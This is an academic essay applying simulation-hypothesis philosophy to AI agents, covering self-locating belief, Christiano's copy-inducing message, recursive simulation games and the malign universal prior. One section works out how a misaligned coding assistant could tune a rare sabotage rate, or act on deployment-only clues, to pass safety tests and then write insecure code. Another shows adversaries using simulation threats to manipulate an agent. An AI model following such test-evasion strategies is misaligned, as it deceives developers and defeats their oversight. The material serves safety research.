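None of these claims would make it false that there are tables. If physicists discovered that electrons were made of bits, there would still be electrons, just as quantum mechanics didn't show that there are no chairs. Many religious people believe that someone created the universe, and they don't conclude that they have no hands. Even taken together, Chalmers's three claims are compatible with our having hands. In his view they describe the same situation as the matrix hypothesis, so someone who learned that they had always lived in a matrix would still have hands, but would have learned something surprising about what hands are.

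One objection is that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, so a simulation of physics is not physics. Chalmers replies with two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physical space and time could turn out to underlie real physics. The second is that if a computation could do this, it doesn't matter how it is implemented or whether anyone intended it as a simulation. He adds the condition that the simulated objects must cause our experiences of them in the right way, so a simulation with nobody connected to it is still only a simulation.

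This view is still contested. Chalmers (2024) restates it in *The Simulation Hypothesis* while replying to commentators on his book *Reality+*. He holds that the objects around us are real even if we are in a simulation, that we can't know we are not in one, and that life in one can be good. Terry Horgan disputes the first claim, and Christopher Peacocke disputes the first two.

Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion holds best for a simulation that covers a whole world from beginning to end and includes the agent throughout. He discusses several others in which more of the agent's beliefs would be false:

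- If someone has only just created the agent and its simulation, false memories included, the agent is mostly right about the present and wrong about the past.
- An agent that recently entered a simulation is right about the past and wrong about the present. Someone who spent yesterday in a simulated Las Vegas and thinks "I am in a casino" is wrong, because years of life outside have tied "casino" to real casinos.
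- A simulation may contain only the agent's immediate surroundings, which the simulators extend as it moves. The agent is right about the room it is in and wrong about distant places.

Chalmers compares the simulation of immediate surroundings to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who lives among actors and props without knowing it. He thinks being Truman would be worse than spending one's whole life in a matrix, because Truman is wrong about so much beyond the objects in front of him.

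An adversary with limited resources would probably build something closer to Truman's town than to a whole universe. The rival company needs to simulate only a greenhouse, an owner and perhaps a few days of weather. If the program has only ever interacted with this software, Chalmers's argument suggests that its thought "the vent is open" is true, since a virtual vent is open. But "the owner wants the door code" may be false whether its words refer to virtual things or physical ones. Chalmers doubts that "friend" can shift its meaning as easily as "Tucson" does, and "wants" seems similar to "friend". If a script generates the owner's messages, only the rival company wants the code.

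The simulators may also interfere with events, in which case the inhabitants have less control over their lives than they think. Chalmers says the same would be true of a world with an interfering god. That is a fair answer if the question is whether tables exist. But the whole purpose of an adversary's simulation is to interfere, so the deception that Chalmers's view still allows may be all the adversary needs.

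### Evidence that the hypothesis may undermine

Even if the agent can mean that it is simulated, it still needs a reason to believe this, and the usual reasons come from science. Bostrom's argument uses estimates of how much computation a human mind requires and how much a mature civilisation could supply. But if we are simulated, the brains and computers that scientists have studied are simulated too. We can infer from them what is possible in the simulators' world only if the simulators copied the relevant facts from it.

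Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, simulations are obviously possible. If we are not, we can take the evidence at face value, and it supports his claim that one of his three possibilities is true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the second part of this answer is confused as a reason to believe that we are simulated. It covers only cases in which we are not simulated, so none of their probability can count toward the hypothesis that we are.

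Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of simulation argument. In the first, people draw a map of the world as science describes it, including the simulations their descendants will run, and realise that they can't tell where on it they are. He thinks this argument works only if somebody else on the map has exactly the same observations as they do. He can see which books are on his shelf, but future historians won't know this, so nobody in a simulation on his map sees those same books, and he can tell where on the map he is.

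Carlsmith agrees that this feels like cheating. Suppose a scientist is in a room where a machine will create nine copies of whoever is inside. The copies will have the same experiences as the original except for random specks of light in their visual field. The scientist would be silly to feel reassured by one particular speck. But anyone who ignores the speck has to disbelieve one part of the map, that the copies see different specks, while still believing another part, that there are nine of them. Carlsmith calls this "selective skepticism" and thinks it needs a justification.

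His repaired version bases the justification on the prior. Before making any observations, the reasoner considers a world with one original twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and asks which of the ten a certain bookshelf will turn up in. Nothing about the books favours any of the ten possibilities, so the reasoner gives them equal weight. Seeing the books later doesn't change the weights, because the books appear in all ten possibilities. The unsimulated possibility therefore has a probability of at most 10%, and if it has 5%, the simulated ones together have at least 45%. An unequal prior may still favour the simulated possibilities. If each is ten times less likely than the unsimulated one, but there are 1,000 of them, together they are 100 times more likely.

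The greenhouse program could use either kind of argument. Suppose it learns from its logs that a rival plans to run 1,000 copies of it on invented weather. It might reason that its readings come from a real storm this morning, that the copies will see other storms, and that it must therefore be the original. This is the same kind of argument as in the bookshelf example. The repaired argument depends on how likely the program should have thought it, before seeing any weather, that a storm like this would appear in the real greenhouse rather than in one of the invented ones.

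Carlsmith is wary of his repaired version too. It requires a judgement about which worlds are similar enough to warrant similar priors, and the result can depend on how we describe them. Also, if there is even a slight chance of a world with enormous numbers of simulations, the same arithmetic seems to make that world more probable than the one we appear to live in, even when all our evidence suggests that simulation is impossible. We can limit the arithmetic to worlds with equal numbers of observers, but whether we should depends on the rules for counting observers.

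The repaired argument also requires more of the agent's concepts than the original did, though Carlsmith doesn't put it this way. The agent originally had only to locate itself in the world it has learned about, but now it has to describe other worlds, including some that produced its own. An agent whose words all refer to things inside one simulation may find this hard. A Bayesian with a universal prior could do it more easily, because its hypotheses are programs and it doesn't need to have encountered a world to write a program for it.

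### Asking what will happen next

The physicist Markus Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, would replace the question of where one is with that of what one should expect to observe next. He illustrates the difference with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run him in a simulated world. The patient asks whether he will wake up there. His doctor replies that this is not a real question, since everyone knows that a man will die and a computer will run a program. Müller thinks the patient has asked something important that a complete description of the physical facts does not answer. Interviewing the simulated patient wouldn't answer it either, because he would say he had woken up whatever the true answer was.

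In Müller's theory, an agent is its "self state", which is all the information that makes it up at a given moment. A self state x can occur in many places at once, such as a brain and several computers. Müller proposes as a law that P(y | x), the probability that state y comes next, is whatever an ideal method of induction would predict from x. In his mathematical model, this is a version of algorithmic probability, which roughly means that y is likely if a short program can compute it from x. P(y | x) doesn't depend on how many copies of x there are in the world.

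For Müller, "I am in a simulation" is meaningless as a statement of fact, because a self state is not located in any one of the places where it occurs. He thinks a version about future observations can still make sense, such as whether life will continue as usual or the moon will vanish in a few seconds and a strange creature will appear and announce that it is the simulator. Induction favours life as usual, however many simulations there are, so he rejects Bostrom's step from "most people like us are simulated" to "we are probably simulated".

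He also distinguishes between isolated simulations and those in which the simulators interfere. If nobody intervenes in a simulation after starting it, its inhabitants can say that they live in a world of their own just as correctly as they can say that they live in a simulation. The claim "we are in a simulation" is informative to them only if information gets in from outside. The demon's proponent in the 2025 exchange similarly treated the hypothesis as a prediction about what follows each action.

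To influence the agent through a simulation, an adversary has to influence the simulation, so the hypothesis can be meaningful by Müller's standard, at least when the adversary intervenes while the simulation is running. But his theory also predicts that the agent would probably not experience the intervention. In his example, someone watching a simulated woman called Charlie places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house, and the Charlie on the screen is astonished. According to Müller, the probabilities of what Charlie herself will experience next depend only on her self state, which has not changed. She therefore probably goes on living in her ordinary world without the rabbit, and the astonished woman on the screen is a different being with Charlie's memories.

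If this is right, an agent has little reason to expect that an adversary's interventions will ever happen to it. This won't reassure the engineers, who care about what the machine does. If the rival's copy gives up the door code, the company has the code, whatever the agent experienced. Müller acknowledges that nobody can check his law from outside, because each observer can confirm such predictions only privately. The law also assumes an ideal method of induction, and the method in his mathematical model is closely related to the universal prior that Christiano suspected was malign.

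His question is useful even without the law. A program can answer "What will I observe if I open the vent?" with very few concepts and no word for simulation, and it can learn from the result.

### Three training histories

Putnam and Chalmers wrote about people and brains. Applying their views to AI agents is an inference that assumes a trained network has states with something like reference. If externalism is right, three versions of the greenhouse program could print "I am simulated" and the sentence could have a different meaning in each.

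| Training history | What "vent" refers to | What "I am simulated" could mean | Is it true in a simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the engineers' software, from start to finish | A virtual vent | "I run on a computer of the kind found in my world" or "some computation generates my inputs" | False if it is about computers in its world, true if it is about computation in general |
| Records of the outside world, followed by a run in a simulation | A real vent | What the engineers mean by it | Yes |
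| Months in the engineers' software, then a real greenhouse, then the rival's simulation | A virtual vent at first, perhaps a real one later | "I am in the engineers' software" or "I am in some simulation" | In the rival's simulation, only if it means "some simulation" |

The program that has only known the engineers' software most resembles Putnam's brain in a vat. Its world may contain a virtual computer running a weather model that everyone calls a simulation. If the program learned the word from this example, "I am simulated" means that it is running on a virtual computer like that one, which is false. If it has the general idea of a computation that generates somebody's inputs, the sentence is true. If it has no state that means either of these things, as may be the case for a controller trained only on temperatures, the hypothesis is true of the program, but the program can't consider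 it.

The program trained on outside records resembles the woman whose brain was put into a vat last night. Its logs came from real thermometers, and its manuals were written by people who had opened real vents. Putnam's Martian lacked even an indirect link like this. If such links are enough, the program's words mean what ours do, and it can be right when it suspects a simulation. It can also be badly deceived. If it says "The vent is open" when the only open vent is virtual, it is wrong, although a program that had always been inside the simulation would be right to say so. A language model trained on human text is in the same position as the program trained on outside records, at least for words it learned from that text.

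The program that moved between environments is a harder case. According to Chalmers, what a person's words refer to depends on the reality in which they have lived most of their life. On this view, the program's "vent" still refers to virtual vents when the engineers first connect it to real ones, and "the vent is open" could be false even when a real vent is open in front of it. After some years in real greenhouses, the word presumably refers to real vents, but Chalmers's account does not determine when the change happens. Copies that the engineers make on different days might therefore mean different things by the same word.

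The program's word "simulated" could also have become a name for one particular simulation. During training, the engineers might have rewarded the program for reporting "simulated" whenever it was in their software and "real" whenever it was in the greenhouse. It would then have learned to recognise their software rather than simulations in general. When the rival company runs the program in its own simulation and the program reports "not simulated", the report may be true in the program's own terms, since it isn't in the engineers' software. An engineer who reads "simulated" in the ordinary sense will be misled.

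Two copies of a program can therefore pass the same vocabulary test and still differ in whether they can state the hypothesis. To tell them apart, it would help to know where each word's training examples came from, and whether the program applies "simulated" to simulations unlike any it has trained in. An agent that can't state the hypothesis can't respond to a threat that depends on it, such as Nelson's promise to switch off a simulated copy that attacks. But the thief with the recorded readings can still fool that agent, even if it has no concept of a thief.

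## Counting the copies: how likely is the agent to be a simulated one?

Suppose the greenhouse program can state the hypothesis and learns that the rival company is running copies of it. It then needs a self-locating belief, a belief about which of several indistinguishable observers it is. Philosophers debated such beliefs before anyone applied them to AI, and their standard example involves a villain on the moon.

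### Dr. Evil's duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences, including reading this message, and the Force will torture him unless he acts as Dr. Evil would if he were surrendering. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give himself a 50% chance of being the duplicate and should surrender. His memories of growing up as an evil mastermind don't help him tell which one he is, because the duplicate has them too.

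Elga's principle, which he calls Indifference, is that two predicaments deserve equal probability if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly the same from the inside. Without the first condition, everyone would have to think it as likely as not that they were a brain in a vat, which Elga considers absurd. He thinks we may reasonably give very little probability to a hypothesis that makes most of our beliefs about the world false. But once we accept that the world contains deceived people in our exact state, he doesn't think we may favour the possibility that we aren't one of them. In a story he credits to the philosopher Hartry Field, a maintenance man dusts some brains in vats and notices that they are all receiving the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If there are many of them, he should be confident that he is one.

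The argument for Indifference concerns a sleeper called Al. While he sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and, whatever the result, make a duplicate of him. When he wakes, he doesn't know how the coin landed or which of the two he is. Elga makes three claims about what he should believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. It would still be 10% if he learned that he was Al, because the duplication didn't depend on the coin.
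3. It would still be 10% if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second and third claims imply that "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45% each. "Heads and Al" gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate", so Al has a 50% chance of being Al.

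To support the third claim, Elga changes the experiment so that only one person wakes up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows exactly what the third claim supposes. Elga thinks this person learns nothing about the coin from waking, since somebody was going to wake in this state either way.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object that this is circular. Suppose Al would have been 90% sure of being Al in the original experiment. When he wakes in the changed one, his probability of heads should rise to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 50%. It stays at 10% only if he starts out 50% sure of being Al, which is what Elga wants to prove. Elga replied to them that the third claim could be a premise that is appealing in its own right. They don't find it appealing, though they accept Indifference as a reasonable default.

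In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) also rejects the default. He distinguishes risk, as in roulette, where a player has good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where nobody has such a reason. He thinks Dr. Evil's identity is uncertain. Symmetry requires Dr. Evil to treat both possibilities alike, but he can do that by giving each a range of probabilities, say 20% to 80%. Weatherson also shows that Indifference creates a problem when there are infinitely many duplicates. Someone with infinitely many numbered duplicates would have to give each number a probability of zero, while being certain of having one of them.

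Another of Weatherson's objections is easier to answer for software. A student wakes in one of 1,000 cells whose colours run gradually round the whole colour circle, so that each cell looks the same as its neighbours. If she must always give neighbouring cells equal probability, then all the cells are equally likely, and she must think a red cell as likely as a green one even while looking at a green wall. Weatherson suggests repairs to the definition. Engineers can check whether two instances of a program have the same code, memory and inputs bit for bit, so "indistinguishable" can have an exact meaning for software.

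Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own, each of which would suffer if it ever surrendered. The Force could respond by creating thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil could then create millions.

### A message that asks for copies

Christiano notes in his Arbital essay that an AI can have Dr. Evil's weakness. In his example, a message asks an imitator, A, to run a program, P, that would create N copies of A, all in exactly A's current state. The message adds that there is a small chance that A's computer has already been compromised in this way, in which case P is already running.

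The real human would discard the message, but the human's stand-in inside P would run P. An imitator that samples from its predictions will therefore run P with a probability equal to its probability of being simulated. But that depends on whether P runs, which depends partly on A. Let p be the probability that A runs P, and e the probability that an attack is already under way. The probability that a simulation runs is then

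q = e + p − ep

because at least one of the two things has to happen. Christiano considers two rules for getting from q to the probability of being simulated.

The first rule weights by expected copies. There are qN simulated copies on average and one instance outside, so p = qN/(qN + 1). Rearranging gives

p = N(1 − p)(e + p − ep)

If e is one in a million and N is 10, e hardly matters and the equation is close to p = 10p(1 − p), so p is about 0.9.

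The second rule weights worlds first. It starts with the probability q that P runs at all, and then multiplies by the chance of being one of the N copies among the N + 1 instances, so p = qN/(N + 1). Substituting for q gives

p(N + 1) = N(e + p − ep), and therefore p = eN/(1 + eN)

| Copies (N) | Prior chance of attack (e) | p, weighting by expected copies | p, weighting worlds first |
|---|---|---|---|
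| 10 | one in a million | about 0.9 | about 0.00001 |
| 1 million | one in a million | 0.999999 | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | one in a million | above 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 or 0.9 | 0 |

With a billion copies, A will almost certainly run P under either rule. Christiano writes that p is close to 1 under both rules once N exceeds 1/e. This slightly overstates p for the second rule, which gives only 0.5 at N = 1/e and reaches 0.91 at N = 10/e.

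Much of this comes from feedback. If A were certain to discard the message, its chance of being simulated under the second rule would be at most one in a million, however many copies the message mentioned. But A's suspicion makes it slightly willing to run P, which makes a simulation slightly more likely, and that justifies more suspicion. This feedback raises the probability about tenfold with ten copies and almost to certainty with a billion.

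The case e = 0 is stranger, because no attacker exists apart from whoever sent the message. The first rule becomes p = pN/(pN + 1), which has two solutions, p = 0 and p = 1 − 1/N. At p = 0, A discards the message and there are no copies. At p = 1 − 1/N, A usually runs P because it expects copies that exist only if it runs P. The first solution is unstable. If A starts with a one-in-a-million chance of running P and N is 10, applying the rule repeatedly raises this to about one in 100,000, then one in 10,000, and so on up to 0.9.

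Under either rule, an AI that always takes the single most likely decision, instead of sampling, would have two consistent policies with ten copies, even when e is one in a million. If it always runs P, ten of its eleven instances are simulated, and running P is the best prediction. If it never runs P, it is almost certainly not simulated, and discarding the message is the best prediction.

As in Yudkowsky's scenario, the copies needn't come from A's own computer. Christiano expected the problem to be especially likely in systems that already have an adversary, because the adversary then has a reason to run the copies or to promise to run them.

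### Two assumptions and a way of ignoring both

Both rules satisfy Indifference, because they assign equal probability to all N + 1 instances if P is running. They differ in how probable they make it that P is running, which Indifference doesn't determine.

Christiano's first rule is what philosophers call the self-indication assumption, under which a world becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains in one's own situation. His second rule is a version of the self-sampling assumption, under which one reasons as if one were a random member of some class of observers in whichever world is actual. In his version, the class contains only observers in exactly the same state as oneself, and having more of them does not make a world more probable.

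The self-indication assumption gives whoever writes the message a lot of power, because they choose N. Unless A's probability that the claim is true falls at least as fast as N grows, the writer can make A as confident as they like that it is simulated by adding zeros to N. Carlsmith had the same worry about worlds with enormous numbers of simulations. If A's own decision can create the copies, ten are enough, as the table shows.

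Under the self-sampling assumption, A's probability of being simulated depends on things that seem irrelevant. Suppose that A is certain to discard the message, that only one company uses A, and that this company has a one-in-a-million chance of being attacked with a billion copies. A's chance of being simulated is then about one in a million. Now suppose that a million companies use A, all the instances are in the same state, and exactly one company is under attack. The same world then contains a billion simulated instances and a million others, so A should be 99.9% sure that it is simulated. All that has changed is that other companies have bought the same product. The self-indication assumption gives 99.9% in both cases.

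Christiano's third option is "Who cares about simulations anyway?" A person who found the message ridiculous would throw it away, and an AI can learn to predict like that person. Then p is 0 whatever N is, and sending the message achieves nothing. The training designs described earlier were attempts to produce such an AI. If there is an attack, though, N of the N + 1 instances are wrong about where they are. An agent that ignores its copies also misses the benefits it could sometimes get from them.

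### Agents that simulate each other

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study AI agents that use simulation to cooperate. Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before the agents act, a device simulates the two of them playing and shows them the result. If the simulated agents have no such device, an agent that sees a simulation still defects, because it knows that it is real and that its choice can no longer affect its opponent's.

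In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. Each time, the device runs another simulation with a high probability s, such as 99%. Otherwise, the agents at that level have to act immediately. Only the real agents' actions have payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with probability s of another round after each one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and reality to the last.

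Results about repeated games therefore carry over. The folk theorem, for example, implies that if s is high enough, any achievable set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. Mutual cooperation is one such outcome, but some others are very unfair, and mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

The proof also works from the point of view of an agent inside the game. Whatever an agent has seen in the simulations below it, the probability that there are n more levels above it is sⁿ(1 − s). With s = 0.99, it has a 1% chance of being real. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. Suppose also that both agents cooperate until they see a defection and then always defect. An agent that defects has a 1% chance of getting 5 and a 99% chance of getting 1, an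 average of 1.04, while an agent that cooperates gets 3. An agent certain it was real would defect and expect 5, but its simulated copies would reason the same way, so the real agents would end up with 1 each.

This calculation gives the same result under both of Christiano's rules, the self-indication assumption and the narrow self-sampling assumption. By the time an agent acts, it knows how many levels are below it, and only one level in the stack has that number. No two instances of the agent are in the same state when they choose, so there are no identical copies to count. The rules would give different results if the agents had to consent to each simulation before it ran, because they would then be deciding without knowing their level.

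Self-sampling with a wider class of observers gives a different answer even here, which Kovarik and colleagues count against it. In their example, a game lasts one round if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. A player who remembers everything and knows that this is the first round should presumably give tails a probability of 1/2. But if the player counts both rounds as ones it might have been in, its chance of being in the first is 1 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so the probability of tails falls to 1/3.

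Elga's Force threatened to torture the duplicate, which has no effect on an agent that cares only about the real world. In the recursive game, a simulated agent cooperates because a real one is watching. This motive seems more realistic for many AI agents, because their designers will usually want them to care about real results.

An AI agent can reasonably wonder whether it is simulated. It can know how the world works, who runs the simulations and how many there are, and still not know which instance it is, whereas a person who found out that they lived in a simulation would have to revise their whole picture of the world. Kovarik and colleagues answer the objection that a conscious agent could always tell the difference by arguing that an AI perceives its environment only as a stream of bits, which somebody can make identical whether or not the environment is simulated. Simple agents already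 go through tests that they can't tell from deployment, so if they could reason about the question, their doubt would be justified.

How hard it is to make the streams identical depends on the task. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does. They each submit a program that takes a list of numbers and returns a donation of up to $100,000, and a trusted third party runs the nested simulations. The numbers are the programs' only input. If the programs had to make the payments through Alice's and Bob's online accounts, the third party would need a convincing replica of each bank's systems.

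### Tests that the agent cannot recognise

Developers who test an AI before deploying it are in a similar position to the third party. Their tests depend on the assumption that the agent can't tell a test from the real world, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out. Game theorists say a player has imperfect recall if it can forget what it knew or did. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of an AI that has to act in the real world without knowing how it acted in simulation. Imperfect recall differs from merely lacking information about the world. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a lone player may do strictly better by randomising, but only if it is forgetful.

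Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show why with an example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and will then use it 10,000 times, but only if no test catches it writing insecure code. The company starts with a 50% probability that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random 1% of the time, passing every test would lower this probability to less than 1 in 20,000.

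A strategic assistant would choose its rate of sabotage, d. If it can't tell tests from real work, and gets nothing from writing secure code, it maximises

(1 − d)^1000 × d × 10,000

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of times it then expects to succeed. Never sabotaging gains it nothing, and always sabotaging gets it caught at once. The best rate is 1 in 1,001, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing and then about ten successes. So when an assistant passes, the company should still think it about 27% likely to be misaligned. Ten times as many tests would leave that figure almost unchanged, because the assistant would sabotage more rarely, but would reduce the expected successes to about one.

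If the assistant values secure work in deployment at more than about a thousandth of the value of sabotage, its best policy is never to sabotage. If it dislikes secure work as much as it likes sabotage, it has to sabotage more than half the time for deployment to be worthwhile to it, and the tests will almost certainly catch it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these two effects disciplining and screening. They find that a developer who commits to a testing scheme can make either effect as strong as desired by adding tests. Without such a commitment, testing helps only if the AI has imperfect recall.

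The assistant compares whole policies, so it never needs to estimate the probability that it is being tested. Its policy determines what share of its runs are tests. If it always complies, 1,000 of its 11,000 runs are tests. If it always sabotages, the company never deploys it, so all its runs are tests.

These results change if the assistant sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in deployment. Suppose that two in every thousand real tasks contain such a clue, and that nothing identifies a test as a test. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, the assistant's best policy is then to comply unless it sees a clue. It passes every test, however many there are, and sabotages about 20 of the 10,000 real tasks, twice as many as when it had no clues. If instead tests are likely to contain clues that they are tests, the absence of a clue suggests deployment, and the assistant may sabotage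 whenever it sees none. The company can then catch it in any test that lacks a clue. Chen and colleagues report that screening still works when the AI has partial information, but this evidently depends on which kind of information it has.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the simple model that enough tests would make harm as small as one likes. Besides noticing clues, a real assistant might find a kind of sabotage the company can't recognise. It would then have no reason to write honest code even in a test, and the company would learn nothing from watching it pass.

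## Setting the prior: the argument that simple priors favour adversarial simulators

Both of Christiano's counting rules need a value for e, the chance that an attack is already under way. The example set e at one in a million without giving a reason. An agent with a universal prior doesn't need to be given e, because its prior already assigns a probability to every hypothesis that a program can express, including hypotheses about attackers. Christiano argued in 2016 that this prior may assign far too much probability to those hypotheses about attackers.

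### The universal prior

Imagine feeding a universal Turing machine a program made of random coin flips. The universal prior of a string of bits x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program contributes about one in a thousand, and a 30-bit program about one in a billion. To predict what follows 0101, the user rescales M(01010) and M(01011) so that they add up to one.

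*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses another common definition, a weighted average of all forecasters that a program can approximate from below. Forecaster i gets the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints i. Leike and Hutter treat the two definitions as equivalent, although they can give different numbers.

A program's running time has no effect on its weight, so "simple" has an odd meaning here. Simulating the entire universe from its beginning may count as simpler than simulating one greenhouse, because the early universe may take fewer bits to describe. Ignoring running time also makes the prior uncomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no scientist or AI system could therefore predict anything with it. At best they could use an approximation.

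### Christiano's argument

Suppose the greenhouse's owner connects a camera to a predictor that uses this prior, and relies on the forecasts for an important decision. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a detailed version of Christiano's argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The programs that matter are the ones that print the camera's past readings correctly. One of them describes our universe and adds a bridge rule, which says where in that universe to read off the observations. The bridge rule is long, because it has to pick out one camera on one planet.
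2. Some very short programs describe other universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, takes only a few bytes.
3. In some of these universes, agents with goals evolve and eventually control most of what is there.
4. These agents discover that their physics is simple, and infer that programs describing their universe have a lot of weight in somebody's universal prior. They work out which places a short program would read its output from, and take control of those places.
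5. They look for users of the prior who face important decisions, simulate them, and write out what the users are about to observe. Their program therefore predicts the camera correctly and keeps its weight.
6. When a decision comes up that they care about, they write something else, and the user acts on a false forecast.

The program in step 6 is a malign hypothesis, and it is also the simulation-based deception hypothesis in the form of a program.

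Xu argues that a predictor which is accurate for years and then lies need not be a longer program than one that is simply accurate, because nobody has to write the lie into it. The program contains only some physics and a rule for reading the output, and the agents who evolve inside it come up with the plan to lie themselves.

He uses an invented language to illustrate how a short description can be indirect. In this language, programmers must type every character of a command ten times, so the shortest way to write most programs is to type one command, exec, which runs ordinary Python code in quotation marks. If the invented language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

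### The update the user's prior leaves out

The owner knows that somebody is feeding these readings into a predictor, that the predictor uses one particular universal machine, and that an important decision depends on the result. The formula for M uses none of these facts, but the simulators use all of them. They try to predict only the sequences that people feed into predictors like the owner's, not every sequence that a camera, a star or a dust cloud might produce. Christiano calls this the "anthropic update".

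Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior in which the simulators' own universe is simple, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the simulators can give the sequences they care about between a billion and a trillion times as much probability, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

This omission changed Wyeth's mind. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he says he used to think the universal prior was correct, so if it gave simulators significant weight, people should take them seriously too. He now thinks the prior is mistaken, because an agent using it doesn't expect to be running on a computer. The agent is surprised to find that its observations come from inside a robot, and it gives too much credit to a hypothesis that explains this.

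### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth gives names to the two universes in the argument. Predictoria is the real universe, in which an agent uses the prior. Adversaria is a simple universe whose inhabitants simulate Predictoria in order to influence that agent. Each hypothesis needs laws of physics, starting conditions and a pointer to the observations:

- **Real:** Predictoria's laws, its starting conditions, and a pointer to the agent's sensor.
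- **Simulated:** Adversaria's laws, its starting conditions, and a pointer to the right simulation and the right sensor in it.

If the simulators run many different universes, the pointer in the simulated hypothesis also has to specify which one, so a description of Predictoria appears in both hypotheses and cancels out. The simulated hypothesis also has to describe Adversaria, which takes extra bits. But it needs fewer bits to locate the sensor, because Adversaria's inhabitants only simulate places where somebody makes decisions, while the real hypothesis has to distinguish the sensor from every rock and cloud. Wyeth concludes that the comparison depends mostly on whether describing Adversaria's physics takes more bits than a pointer to our planet.

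The lengths in this table are invented, but they show how the comparison works.

| Part of the description (bits) | Real | Simulated, simple Adversaria | Simulated, less simple Adversaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictoria's laws and starting conditions | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Adversaria's laws and starting conditions | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Where Adversaria keeps its simulations | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Which sensor in Predictoria | 300 | 170 | 170 |
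| Total | 550 | 520 | 570 |

With the simple version of Adversaria, the simulated hypothesis is 30 bits shorter than the real one and gets about a billion times its weight. With the less simple version, the simulated hypothesis is 20 bits longer, and the agent should think it is about a million times more likely to be real than simulated. The two versions differ by 50 bits, or about six bytes.

Nobody can estimate these lengths nearly that well. Xu adds up the lengths of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that might produce intelligent life, and a rule for reading the output, and gets about 16 bytes. But he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits). Wyeth can't tell which description is shorter either, though he doubts that Adversaria takes many more bits to specify than the pointer it replaces.

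### Do a trillion simulations weigh a trillion times as much?

Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai that simple priors strongly favour the simulators. Suppose both universes have the same laws, and Adversaria builds a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria with hidden nanobots in them. Dai argues that each replica has about as much weight as the real Predictoria, because specifying it takes the same laws, different starting conditions and a pointer of similar length. Adversaria's technology needs no extra description, since it develops from the starting conditions. Together, the replicas would then far outweigh the original if civilisations like Predictoria fairly often turn into civilisations like Adversaria.

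A factor of a trillion is about 40 bits, which in the table would turn the less simple Adversaria's 20-bit deficit into a 20-bit lead.

But a program that makes a prediction has to read its output from one particular simulation, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. Each simulation therefore gets about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have had, and adding up all trillion gives back the original amount:

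10¹² × 2^(−40) ≈ 0.9

In a comment under his own post, Wyeth likewise denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one.

Dai's claim can still be right in some cases. If the pointer consists of coordinates, one replica's coordinates may be no longer than the real planet's, and then a trillion replicas outweigh the planet because a short, vague pointer is more likely to hit one of them. But the simulators could get the same benefit from a single simulation in a place that is easy to describe. However many simulations they run, the combined weight can't exceed that of the program for Adversaria itself. The relevant quantity is the number of bits needed to find the simulations as a group, which the table already includes in its third row.

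### What Adversaria has to manage

Wyeth adds that Adversaria has to be computationally simple and still evolve intelligent life. If its program specified intelligence directly, the real hypothesis could use the same specification to find intelligent beings in Predictoria, without Adversaria. Wyeth also requires life to evolve fairly quickly, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Xu points out that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so an instruction to start reading at one of them may be only slightly longer than an instruction to start at zero. The simulators would then have to be ready at one of those particular times.

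The inhabitants also need a lot of computing power, and they have to care about universes they will never visit. Wyeth suspects caring about such universes is a philosophical mistake. Xu accepts that the inhabitants could use the computation for other things they value, but thinks influence over many universes might justify using it this way.

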